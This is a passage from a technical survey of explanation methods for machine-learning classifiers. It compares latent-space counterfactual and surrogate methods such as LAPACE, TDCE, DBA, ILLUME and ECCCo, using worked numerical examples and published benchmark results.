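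Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE with a random forest and a neural network on four datasets. Two had only numerical columns. The other two were Adult, with six numerical and seven categorical columns, and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending with three numerical and four categorical columns. Every method they compared except DiCE always found a valid counterfactual. LAPACE's counterfactuals were the most plausible on every dataset, as measured by the local outlier factor, which compares the density of real data around a record with the density around its neighbours.

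The end points of the paths also had perfect stability under small changes to x, but only because every applicant gets the same five records. Such a record may be a useful target, but only the earlier points on the path contain information about the particular applicant.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder, like other variational autoencoders, works less well with many categorical columns. They generated an artificial dataset from each autoencoder, trained a new random forest on it, and measured how well this forest predicted b's labels on real records. Compared with a forest trained on real records, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points or less on the purely numerical datasets, but by about 6 to 8 points on COMPAS and 13 on Adult.

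The decoding may cause part of the problem. The decoder computes a separate value between 0 and 1 for each one-hot column and rounds it. With three occupations, the values 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 would all round to 0 and leave the applicant without an occupation, while 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 would produce two occupations. Picking the highest value, or using Gumbel-Softmax, would prevent this.

LAPACE can also correct points on the path that break a constraint on the columns, by moving the latent code along the decoder's gradient. In a test with five random constraints per record, it always found a valid counterfactual that satisfied all five. However, directly overwriting the values that broke constraints in LAPACE's records worked equally well, and the test used only the numerical datasets.

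#### A Gaussian-process autoencoder

*An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses the latent space only to judge how realistic a record is. Its encoder and decoder each have a fixed layer of random cosine functions followed by one trained linear layer. This design approximates a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of functions, and leaves few weights to train.

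A linear classifier on the codes trains together with the autoencoder. After training, the method also estimates the probability density p of the codes. To find a counterfactual, it looks for the change δ to the original columns that minimises

½ ‖δ‖² − β · ln p(E(x + δ))

while keeping the code of x + δ on the classifier's decision boundary. The first term keeps the change small. The second favours records whose codes lie in a dense region, with β setting its weight. Since the search changes the columns themselves, it can keep immutable ones fixed by setting their part of δ to zero. The decoder shapes the latent space during training but takes no part in the search.

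On five datasets, 99% of the counterfactuals got the target label. On Adult, their average squared distance from the original was 0.28, compared with 0.80 for C-CHVAE. Wachter's search also averaged 0.28 but succeeded in only 76% of cases.

The test applies the method to a model made of the autoencoder's own encoder and its classifier. This model was designed to be easy to search, so the test does not show how well the method would explain an unrelated black box. The method also does little to handle categorical columns. Its distance covers only numerical columns, and its update rule for δ has no step that turns fractional one-hot values back into a valid category.

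#### Diffusion in the original columns

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025), by the same three researchers, presents a method without a latent space. Its generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from records step by step. The noise added to numerical columns is normally distributed. In categorical columns, each noising step has a small chance of replacing the category with a random one.

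To explain x, TDCE adds noise to it and then removes the noise in steps, using b's gradient to steer each step towards the target label. For a categorical column, it adds a multiple of this gradient to the logarithms of the category probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 for clerk, 0.3 for driver and 0.2 for cashier, adding 1 to driver's log-probability raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.54. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the categories continuous until the last step, when TDCE picks the category with the largest value.

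At every step, TDCE sets immutable columns to a suitably noisy version of their original values, so the other columns can adapt to them. Restoring the original values only at the end could produce an unrealistic combination.

Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature τ improves the mathematical approximation behind the guidance but makes the gradients unreliable. In the example with three occupations, the derivative of driver's share with respect to its own score is 0.25 at τ = 1, 0.50 at τ = 0.1, and practically zero at τ = 0.01. When it vanishes, b's gradient no longer reaches the categories, and the guidance can change the label only through the numerical columns. So Gumbel-Softmax can itself cause feature-type bias if τ is too low. Zhang and colleagues chose τ separately for each dataset from values between 0.1 and 5.

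TDCE's counterfactuals got the target label in 94% of cases on Adult and 99% on three other datasets. TDCE took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per 100 records, less than half the time of any search method compared, which took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. The datasets had only one to three categorical columns each, so this was a mild test of how TDCE handles categories.

On a dataset of peer-to-peer loans, b relied mainly on the credit score and much less on the length of the loan. The other methods tended to leave the length unchanged, while TDCE changed it so that the counterfactuals had the same mix of 36-month and 60-month loans as real records of the target class. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage. It makes the records more realistic, but a user could wrongly conclude that loan length matters to b's predictions. Panagiotou and colleagues apply nearly the opposite standard, that a method should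 change columns according to their influence on b.

### Whether plain methods remain competitive

Published scores are a poor guide to which of these methods is best. Three of the papers tested the same older methods on Adult, all using implementations from the CARLA software library. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that got the target label in each paper.

| | TABCF paper | Diffusion paper | Gaussian-process paper |
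|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 99% | 57% | 76% |
| REVISE | 84% | 58% | 81% |
| C-CHVAE | 99% | 61% | 72% |
| The paper's own method | 95% | 94% | 99% |

The papers explain different classifiers and prepare the data differently. Panagiotou and colleagues used four numerical and eight categorical columns, while the diffusion paper used nine numerical and two categorical. These choices changed C-CHVAE's success rate by 38 percentage points, far more than the gap between most new methods and their best competitor. Researchers also tuned their own new methods, while Zhang and colleagues ran the older ones with default settings.

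The tests by Jiang and colleagues make the strongest case for plain methods. They included NNCE, which looks up a nearby real record with the target label, and DRCE, which selects several varied ones. Both methods always found valid counterfactuals and consistently stayed closest to the original record x, and NNCE was also the fastest method tested. A generator could in principle get closer than any real record, because it can create records that are not in the dataset. LAPACE did not, even with the first valid point on its path. One likely reason is that the path starts from the reconstruction of x, which already differs from x.

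This advantage also depends on how much a change of category counts relative to a change in a number. Jiang and colleagues measured closeness as the sum of absolute differences between the prepared columns, and a method that looks up nearby records is bound to do well on a distance similar to the one it uses. Changing jobs may be much harder or easier for an applicant than that distance implies.

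Looking up real records is therefore a sensible first choice when the dataset is large enough to contain similar cases. LAPACE offers more plausible records and several routes from one applicant to the target class. It also avoids showing one customer's real data to another, which a bank usually can't do.

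## Turning a latent explanation back into readable features

Suppose a surrogate fitted to latent codes gives the rule "if z₃ is above 0.7, grant the loan", and the rule agrees with b on 97% of the neighbours. The applicant still learns nothing from it, because z₃ is a mixture of all the encoder's input columns.

The label "z₃" has no fixed meaning. An adversarial autoencoder imposes a standard normal distribution on its codes, and this distribution is the same in every direction. We could therefore rotate all the codes, undo the rotation in the decoder, and have an equally good autoencoder. The simple rule about z₃ would then become a condition on several coordinates, even though b had not changed.

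### Four ways to make the explanation readable

| Approach | What the user sees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Show decoded examples | Images or texts with each label | The user has to work out which differences matter |
| Fit the surrogate to decoded inputs | Weights on words or columns | The input needs readable parts, and parts that vary together share the credit |
| Tie latent directions to attributes | Weights on attributes such as "smiling" | Someone has to annotate data, and the explanation can use only the chosen attributes |
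| Make the encoder readable | Weights or rules on the original columns | The encoder is less flexible, and the columns must already be readable |

ABELE takes the first approach by showing users exemplars and counter-exemplars. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues point out in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) that users then have to find the relevant differences themselves, which is hardest when two images are very similar. A counterfactual that differs from x only in a barely visible detail may therefore explain little, even though it scores very well on the usual measure of closeness.

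XPROA takes the second approach by fitting its surrogate to the words of the decoded texts. This would not help with images, since a weight on a single pixel means little. With tables, the problem is short codes. If the code has two numbers and the record has three columns, codes near z decode to records that lie close to a plane. Adding any multiple of a vector perpendicular to that plane to the surrogate's weights then changes its predictions on the neighbours only by a constant, which the intercept absorbs. The neighbours therefore do not determine the three weights, just as they could not determine the weights of two features that always move together.

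### Attributes chosen by the user

Vlassopoulos and colleagues take the third approach. Someone labels a set of images with attributes such as "smiling" or "blurry". For each attribute, they train a logistic regression, called an annotator, to predict the attribute from the latent code. Its coefficients form a direction θⱼ in the latent space along which attribute j becomes more likely.

Their method, decision-boundary approximation (DBA), works on classifiers with two labels:

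1. Train a variational autoencoder on b's training data and encode x as z.
2. Find the training images with the other label whose codes are closest to z. On the line from z to each of these codes, locate the point where b's label changes by repeatedly halving the interval. Keep the closest such point, z_b.
3. Generate 500 codes around z_b by randomly mixing the points z_b + αθⱼ and z_b − αθⱼ for all attributes, where α sets the size of the neighbourhood. Decode the codes and have b label the images.
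4. Use the annotators to convert each code into a list of attribute probabilities. Fit a logistic regression that predicts b's label from this list.

The coefficients show which attributes to change in order to cross the boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues explain the boundary rather than b's probabilities because many classifiers are poorly calibrated. They add that people refused a mortgage may not care what would lower their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but do care what would have changed the decision.

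A drawback of step 3 is that the generated codes vary only in the directions of the chosen attributes. If b relies on glasses and nobody annotated glasses, the neighbours may hardly differ in whether they show glasses. The surrogate can then match b almost perfectly without including glasses as a feature, so high fidelity does not show that the list of attributes is complete.

#### Artificial flowers with known answers

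To test DBA, Vlassopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that draws flowers from five numbers: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. A flower belongs to class A if it meets two conditions:

0.33 · (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5

0.33 · (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4

Each condition's boundary is a plane in the space of the five numbers. The black box was a neural network that took only the images as input and classified 98.75% of new ones correctly, so its boundary must have been close to these planes. The table shows the cosine similarity between each method's weights and the true coefficients, averaged over 50 test images.

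| | Nearest plane | Better-matching plane |
|---|---|---|
| DBA | 0.858 | 0.925 |
| LIME variant | 0.570 | 0.719 |
| CEM-MAF | 0.458 | 0.640 |
| One linear model for all flowers | 0.403 | 0.454 |

The LIME variant applies LIME's sampling and weighting in DBA's latent space, with the same annotators. CEM-MAF, an earlier method, searches for a single contrasting image and uses the differences in attributes between that image and x as its weights.

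A wide neighbourhood does badly here because longer petals make a flower less likely to meet the first condition and more likely to meet the second. A surrogate that averages over both planes therefore misses the effect of petal length, just as the wide neighbourhood around the parabola missed the effect of x₁. For one test flower, every method except DBA missed petal length.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues also ran a simpler test that used the five numbers directly, without images, a neural network or an autoencoder. DBA scored 0.998 and LIME 0.773 against the better-matching plane. DBA's lead was about as large as before, so it comes mainly from placing the neighbours at the boundary and not from the latent space. The small drop in DBA's score, from 0.998 in this test to 0.925 in the image test, is a rough measure of the error added by the images, the network, the autoencoder and the annotators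 together.

The test favoured DBA in two ways. First, the attributes were the five quantities the program used to draw the flowers, so none was missing, and the program varied them independently. Second, all 50 images were ones that b labelled the same way after reconstruction. This was true of 90% of the test images, up from 74% before Vlassopoulos and colleagues began choosing the version of the autoencoder that best preserved b's probabilities. They consider it hopeless to explain the boundary for an image whose label changes in reconstruction.

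#### Faces

The second test used photographs of celebrities with nine annotated attributes. The black box distinguished smiling women from everyone else with 91.5% accuracy. DBA and the LIME variant performed almost equally well on 30 photographs, pointing towards boundaries at average latent distances of 2.0 and 2.1. Both gave large weights to "male" and "smile", as expected, but they also showed that b responded to open mouths and blurriness. A saliency map could not have shown the effect of blurriness, because blurriness is not located in particular pixels.

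However, an attribute's name can be misleading. Vlassopoulos and colleagues note that if all the men in the annotated photographs have short hair and all the women have long hair, the direction for "male" also represents hair length. People also often open their mouths when they smile, so part of the weight on "open mouth" may reflect smiling. One check is to decode images along each direction and see what else changes.

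### ILLUME: a separate linear map for each record

The fourth approach needs no annotations if the table's columns are already readable. The simplest readable encoder multiplies every record by the same matrix, z = Wx, so anyone can see how much each column contributes to each number in the code. But a single matrix is too rigid for complicated data, and a deep network flexible enough to handle such data is unreadable.

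ILLUME combines the two. Piaggesi et al. train a neural network that takes a record x and returns a matrix W(x), which then encodes that record:

z = W(x) · x

The encoder uses a separate matrix for each record, so each record's encoding is a readable weighted sum of its features, even though the encoder as a whole is not linear. A single surrogate, fitted to the codes of all the training records, then approximates the model b everywhere.

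#### Training the maps

The training starts from the probability that record i would pick record j as its neighbour:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²) / Σᵥ exp(−dᵢᵥ²)

where d is a distance and the sum covers all other records. ILLUME computes these probabilities from the original features, from b's predictions, from the codes and from the matrices. The loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to make the codes' probabilities match those of the features and the predictions, and to make the matrices' probabilities match those of the codes. When two applicants have similar features but b treats them differently, the first two aims conflict and the code is a compromise. The network receives only x, so b's predictions influence the encoding through the loss alone.

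Further penalties can keep the numbers in the code from duplicating one another, and the user can limit how many columns contribute to each number.

The method still needs a distance for mixed records. Piaggesi et al. use cosine distance for the numerical columns and the share of differing entries for the one-hot columns, weighting each part by its number of columns. In a bank marketing table with 10 numerical and 53 one-hot columns, a change of job counts as much as a cosine distance of 0.2 between the numerical values. Cosine distance also ignores magnitude, so an applicant one standard deviation above average in every numerical column counts as identical, on those columns, to one three standard deviations above.

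#### From latent weights to column weights

If the surrogate is a logistic regression, its log-odds are β₀ + Σᵣ βᵣzᵣ. Replacing each zᵣ with its weighted sum of columns gives the importance of column j for this record:

ψⱼ = Σᵣ βᵣWⱼᵣ

Suppose the surrogate predicts whether b grants a loan, with β₀ = 0, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = −1. The values in the table's first row are in standard deviations from the average.

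| | Age | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value x | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight in z₁ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weight in z₂ | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Importance ψ | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ψ times x | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.5 |

For age, the importance is 2 · 0.1 − 1 · 0.4 = −0.2. The last row adds up to −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38, so the surrogate predicts a refusal. The codes z₁ = −0.7 and z₂ = −0.9 give the same result, since 2 · (−0.7) − 1 · (−0.9) = −0.5. The low income is the main reason for the refusal, and the applicant's education counts in favour of a loan. Another applicant would have a different matrix and so different importances, but the same β.

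Changing income also changes the matrix, so raising income by 0.1 would not necessarily raise the log-odds by the 0.08 calculated from ψ. For example, the single-feature encoding z = x² can be written as W(x) · x with W(x) = x. At x = 1, the weight is 1 but the slope is 2, so ψ would show only half of the true effect of a small change.

ILLUME therefore has a stability penalty, the squared difference between W and the encoder's Jacobian, which contains the true slopes. Keeping this penalty small makes it safer to read ψ as an effect, but also restricts the encoder. If the penalty were zero everywhere, doubling all the values in x would double the code. Along any straight line outward from x = 0, the log-odds would then change at a constant rate, so the surrogate could cross its decision boundary at most once.

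#### Converting rules

With a decision tree as the surrogate, ILLUME can translate the rule "if z₃ is above 0.7, grant the loan". Suppose that for one applicant

z₃ = −0.1 · age + 0.4 · income + 0.2 · education

and that the applicant's values are −1, 1.5 and 1. Then z₃ is 0.9 and the rule applies. Its exact translation is that the weighted sum must exceed 0.7, which is readable but awkward. ILLUME can simplify it by moving one column at a time while holding the others fixed, which puts the limit for column j at

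xⱼ + (0.7 − z₃) / Wⱼ₃

This gives the rule "if age is below 1, income is above 1.0 and education is above 0, grant the loan". When the tree's path has several conditions, ILLUME keeps the tightest limit for each column.

The simplified rule looks like one of LORE's, but each limit is correct only if the other two columns keep their original values, so the three limits may not be valid together. For example, an applicant with age at 0.9, income at 1.1 and education at 0.1 would meet all three conditions, yet z₃ would be only 0.37 with the same matrix.

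#### What replaces the neighbourhood

ILLUME learns from real records and b's predictions for them, without generating neighbours. Nearness matters only through the neighbour probabilities in the loss. This avoids unrealistic inputs and makes explanations fast, because a new record needs only one pass through the network. On artificial data, ILLUME took about 0.005 seconds per explanation. LIME took 3 seconds with 4 columns and 28 seconds with 64, while SHAP took 0.1 and 26 seconds respectively. Training ILLUME took 8 to 15 seconds, less than one LIME explanation with 64 columns. With 4 columns, ILLUME takes less total time, including training, after about five explanations compared with LIME or 130 compared with SHAP.

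However, ILLUME cannot tell which of two columns b uses if they always move together in the training data.

The surrogate sometimes gives x a different label from b. In that case, ILLUME looks among the records that b labels the same as x and that the surrogate classifies correctly, finds the one whose code is closest to that of x, and reuses that record's explanation. Piaggesi et al. also describe a version that moves the code and matrix of x towards those of the other record until the surrogate gives the right label.

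They call the result perfect fidelity, but the repair guarantees it, so it is not evidence that the surrogate is good. In the tests below, the surrogate disagreed with b on 12% of the records with 4 columns and 27% of those with 64, and the explanations for those records needed this repair.

### Tests on black boxes with known explanations

In most tests of explanations, a bad score may be the fault of the explanation or of b. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. For example, suppose an explanation marks a bird's body as important, but b still recognises the bird after the tester hides the body. The explanation may be wrong, or b may be behaving strangely on an altered image. Akhavan Rahnama considers it more reasonable to test explanations on a model that is itself readable, though these tests also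 have limits.

Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates artificial classifiers whose correct explanations are known by design. The teex software library includes these classifiers. According to its documentation, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, the true feature importances are the slopes of a random mathematical expression, given by its derivative at a point close to the record.

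Piaggesi et al. explained 2,048 records for each of five such classifiers in every setting. The score is the cosine similarity between the explanation and the true importances, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Each column heading gives the number of informative data columns, then the number of uninformative ones, so 16+48 means 64 columns, 48 of them uninformative.

| | 4+0 | 8+0 | 16+0 | 16+16 | 16+48 |
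|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.588 | 0.476 | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| ILLUME trained without b's predictions | 0.603 | 0.479 | 0.170 | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| LIME | 0.420 | 0.267 | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| SHAP | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.080 |

ILLUME beat LIME and SHAP in every setting, with a substantial lead at 4 and 8 columns. With 64 columns, all the methods are nearly useless. A similarity of 0.077 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, almost a right angle, and a single logistic regression for the whole dataset did slightly better. Most of ILLUME's drop came between 8 and 16 informative columns, before the test added any irrelevant ones, so irrelevant columns are not the main cause.

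The comparison is also unfair to the plain logistic regression. Piaggesi et al. multiplied its coefficients by the record's values before scoring them, but did not do this to ILLUME's weights. The true importances are slopes, and a coefficient is already an estimate of a slope. If the true slopes are (1, 1) and the regression finds them exactly, multiplying by the record (1, −1) gives (1, −1), which has a similarity of 0 to the true slopes. SHAP is at a similar disadvantage, because Shapley values also depend on how far each feature lies from its average. The unmultiplied coefficients would have been a better baseline and might have narrowed ILLUME's lead.

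Training on b's predictions made little difference to these scores, although ILLUME's design puts much weight on it.

For rule explanations, the artificial black boxes were decision trees, and the score measured how close each explanation's limits were to the true ones. Piaggesi et al. also tested Anchors, which produces a local decision rule.

| | 4+0 | 8+0 | 16+0 | 16+16 | 16+48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
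| ILLUME | 0.531 | 0.339 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| LORE | 0.557 | 0.346 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Anchors | 0.402 | 0.326 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.139 |
| Plain decision tree | 0.545 | 0.356 | 0.266 | 0.244 | 0.227 |

ILLUME did better than LORE from 16 columns upwards, but a plain decision tree fitted to the original columns beat ILLUME in every case. This is unsurprising, because the black boxes were trees on those columns. It also shows that when a simple model in the original columns already has the right form, using a latent space adds nothing but errors.

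Another test used artificial datasets with four features whose order of importance is known. Here b was an ensemble of trees trained on the data. The ensemble may not have learned the intended order, so a wrong ranking could come from b rather than the explanation method. On the easiest dataset, ILLUME ranked the features perfectly and LIME almost perfectly. On a three-class dataset with XGBoost as b, ILLUME's rank correlation with the true order was only 0.26. Removing the stability penalty raised it to 0.68 and raised the surrogate's accuracy from 92% to 96%. The penalty makes ψ easier to interpret but can make the explanation less accurate.

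### Results on real data

Piaggesi et al. also explained three kinds of tree ensemble on 18 real datasets, where the true explanations are unknown, so they used two indirect scores. Robustness is the lowest similarity between the explanation of x and those of nearby records with the same label. Their faithfulness score measures whether records with similar predictions get similar explanations. Higher is better for both, but scores for weights can't be compared with scores for rules because they use different measures of similarity.

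| | Robustness | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | | |
| ILLUME | 0.959 | 0.656 |
| LIME | 0.978 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.373 | 0.663 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.414 | 0.485 |
| **Rules** | | |
| ILLUME | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| One linear map for all records | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| LORE | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| Anchors | 0.221 | 0.600 |
| Plain decision tree | 0.439 | 0.605 |

For weights, ILLUME was the only method close to the best on both scores. For rules, it had the highest faithfulness score, but using the same linear map for every record gave rules that were more robust and nearly as faithful. The case for giving each record its own map is therefore stronger for weights than for rules.

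Unlike LIME and SHAP, ILLUME is trained for the properties these scores measure. One term in its loss places records with similar predictions close together, and the stability penalty keeps the maps of similar records alike. Removing the first term lowered the faithfulness score for weights from 0.656 to 0.397, and removing the stability penalty lowered robustness from 0.959 to 0.863, so both parts work as intended.

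The faithfulness score can also penalise correct explanations. Suppose b refuses one applicant because of a low income and another because of missed payments, and its predictions for the two are identical. A method that reports each applicant's reason correctly would score worse on this pair than one that gives both applicants the same explanation.

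## Whether the explanation describes the model or the generator

With ABELE, XPROA and other methods that decode their neighbours, b labels only inputs that the decoder has produced. The function they study is therefore not b itself but

f(z) = b(D(z))

An explanation of f also explains b only if D reproduces the information that b's predictions depend on. ALIME and ILLUME avoid this problem because they use b to label only raw or real records.

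The chain rule shows what can get lost. A small step δ in the latent space changes the output by about

f(z + δ) − f(z) ≈ ∇b(D(z))ᵀ J(z) δ

where J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian. If the decoder draws some pixel the same way for every code, the row of J(z) for that pixel is zero, and b's sensitivity to the pixel drops out of the product however large it is. More generally, two black boxes that agree on everything the decoder can produce get the same surrogate, even if they disagree about real images.

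This would be harmless if the decoder could produce every input that occurs. Real generators fall short of that in at least three ways.

As with ABELE, the neighbourhood surrounds the reconstruction D(E(x)), which b may label differently from x. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explain chest X-ray classifiers with short animations, made by moving a scan's code along the gradient of b(D(z)). Each animation starts from the reconstruction, so its initial prediction is for the reconstruction rather than the patient's scan.

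The generator can also drop details that b relies on if, as Cohen and colleagues warn, its decoder is not expressive enough to represent them. When they explained the same prediction with codes of different lengths, very short codes lost small structures such as ribs, while long ones produced scattered changes that did not clearly alter the disease. Their choice of 4,608 numbers was partly subjective, because explanations from longer codes overlapped better with the areas that experts had marked but gave less convincing animations.

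Finally, the generator may represent rare groups badly. Training minimises the average error, so a group that makes up 2% of the data has little effect on that average. In the ABELE study, the reconstruction error was three times as high for the rarest skin diagnosis as for the most common one.

### A hospital mark that the autoencoder erases

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. The markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Would a latent method have revealed the detector's reliance on them?

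Suppose the mark covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 224-by-224 scan and is brighter than its surroundings by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing it adds only 0.0005 to the mean squared error. If the root mean squared error is 0.08 with the mark intact, erasing the mark raises it to 0.083, so training barely penalises the autoencoder for losing the mark.

Let m be 1 if the mark is present and 0 if not, let s measure the shadow on the lung, and let b's log-odds of pneumonia be 4m + s − 2. The patient's scan has the mark and a shadow of 3. The surrogate is trained only on decoded scans, none of which has the mark, so it learns the rule "pneumonia if s is above 2".

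| Scan | Mark m | Shadow s | b's probability of pneumonia | Label from b | Label from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 1 | 3 | 0.99 | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Reconstruction D(E(x)) | 0 | 3 | 0.73 | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Decoded neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | healthy | healthy |
| x with a milder shadow | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | pneumonia | healthy |

The surrogate matches b on every decoded neighbour, so its fidelity is perfect and its explanation is correct for b(D(z)), but the explanation is wrong for b itself. A doctor would conclude from it that a shadow of 1 would have changed the diagnosis, but b predicts pneumonia for this patient until s falls below −2.

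If b relied on the mark alone, the reconstruction would lose the diagnosis and the fault would be easy to notice. It is more dangerous when b relies on both the mark and other features, because the reconstruction keeps the label.

#### Whether masking would find it

LIME would probably rank the mark above the shadow if the mark fits in one segment and the shadow in another. If greying out those segments sets m and s to 0, LIME with a wide kernel gives coefficients of 0.51 for the mark and 0.36 for the shadow.

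Cutting the mark into four segments would dilute its credit, as with the shape detector. If b detects the mark only when all four segments are visible, each segment gets 0.06 and the shadow gets 0.58, so the mark barely shows in the explanation.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on real chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to training scans with an enlarged heart, varying the share of these scans altered from 0% to 100%. They explained only predictions that the added feature changed, and measured how many of the feature's pixels were in the top 10% of each explanation's ranking.

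Of the five methods that explained an ordinary network, SHAP came closest to the ideal. It masks groups of pixels in the raw image, and it detected the tag extremely well but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a small tag is more likely to fit completely inside one of SHAP's segments. Gifsplanation, which searches a latent space, did less well overall, but so did LIME, another raw-space method. The result therefore favours SHAP rather than raw-space methods in general. Gifsplanation and SHAP also differ in ways other than the use of a decoder, so the test does not isolate the decoder's effect.

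Attri-Net, which gave the most balanced results, also has a generator. The objection to b(D(z)) does not apply to it, because its classifier makes each prediction from the maps that the generator produces, so the generator is part of the model being explained.

### Plausible counterfactuals and faithful ones

A decoder can also make b look more sensible than it is. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) note that any counterfactual with the target label has full fidelity, because b itself assigns the label. They used three methods to change b's label for a handwritten nine to seven. Wachter's search of the raw pixels left the nine almost unchanged, and a method that maximises b's confidence produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's codes, produced a much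 more convincing seven.

The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven. The convincing one looks like a seven because of the autoencoder, so it is not evidence that the network has learned what a seven looks like.

#### Measuring the difference

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles a draw from p(x | target), the distribution of real inputs in the target class. They call it faithful if it resembles a draw from p_θ(x | target), the distribution that the model's own parameters θ imply. To obtain the latter, they treat the classifier as an energy model:

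E_θ(x | target) = −logit of the target class

p_θ(x | target) ∝ exp(−E_θ(x | target))

They draw samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly moving them towards lower energy, adding some noise at each step. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real inputs of the target class.

Their own method, ECCCo, uses no generator. It looks for the input x′ that minimises

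classification loss + λ₁ · distance(x, x′) + λ₂ · E_θ(x′ | target) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The last term, Ω, penalises inputs for which b's prediction is uncertain. It comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to work out which labels are reasonable for an input. Ω grows with the number of such labels. A variant, ECCCo+, searches a space of principal components with as many dimensions as REVISE's code.

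The tests covered eight datasets, including credit records, house prices and images. The table gives the results for California house prices with two kinds of black box, and lower values are better throughout. The joint energy models had learned to generate inputs as well as classify them.

| | Plain networks: unfaithfulness | Plain networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
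|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With plain networks, REVISE's counterfactuals were half as implausible as Wachter's but about as unfaithful, as one would expect if the realism came from the autoencoder. ECCCo's counterfactuals were 9% less unfaithful than Wachter's but far less plausible.

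REVISE and ECCCo+ both search a compressed space. With joint energy models, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo, and ECCCo+ was the most faithful of all. So searching a compressed space need not make a counterfactual unfaithful. It matters more whether b has itself learned what realistic data look like.

On handwritten digits the differences were tiny. With a plain network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter and 0.248 for REVISE.

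#### Doubts about the score

ECCCo minimises the same energy that the unfaithfulness score draws its samples from, so part of its advantage is built in.

More fundamentally, a classifier's predictions do not determine its energy. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same function of x to every logit leaves all predictions unchanged but alters the energy, and with it the samples. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore give the same counterfactual different scores. This problem affects joint energy models less because their training also fits the energy to the data, so the right-hand half of the table is the better evidence.

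The definition is also narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which concerns the model's reasoning. A network may distinguish sevens from nines by a single stroke and have learned nothing about the rest of the digit. A good explanation would identify that stroke, whether or not the rest of the image resembled the network's samples.

Still, the argument about full fidelity doesn't depend on this score. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) would likewise rather have an ugly counterfactual that correctly reveals the features b uses than a beautiful one that doesn't. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also argues that counterfactual methods can miss a classifier's actual decision logic.

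### Counterfactuals that no data support

Raw-space searches have the opposite weakness, since they can end in regions where b had no training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record of the same class without crossing b's boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that may be an artefact of training.

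They looked for such pockets by sampling points around x, out to the nearest correctly classified training record with the other label. They linked the sampled points with that label into chains of small steps and checked whether each chain reached a training record, widening the search where necessary. Depending on the dataset, between 29% and 81% of test records had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The share was highest for data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

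Actual explanation methods did better than this suggests. Laugel and colleagues tested three of them on records where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals the methods returned were justified. The worst result was 63%, on the small iris dataset. LORE, adapted to return single records, scored best or tied for best on every dataset.

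A decoder that stays close to real data should avoid many of these pockets. This helps a loan applicant, who needs a change that will still work after the bank retrains its model. It is a drawback for an auditor, because the explanation may miss that b grants loans to applicants in the pockets. Laugel and colleagues conclude that no existing method satisfactorily provides explanations faithful to both the classifier and the data.

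Requiring realism does not remove all of b's quirks, because some occur on realistic images too. Bender and colleagues therefore search a smoothed copy of b, which adds another learned model to the explanation. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) checks whether a change that flips b's label also flips a retrained model's label. This filters out changes that rely on chance features of b's weights, but it also penalises an explanation that correctly reveals a fault specific to b.

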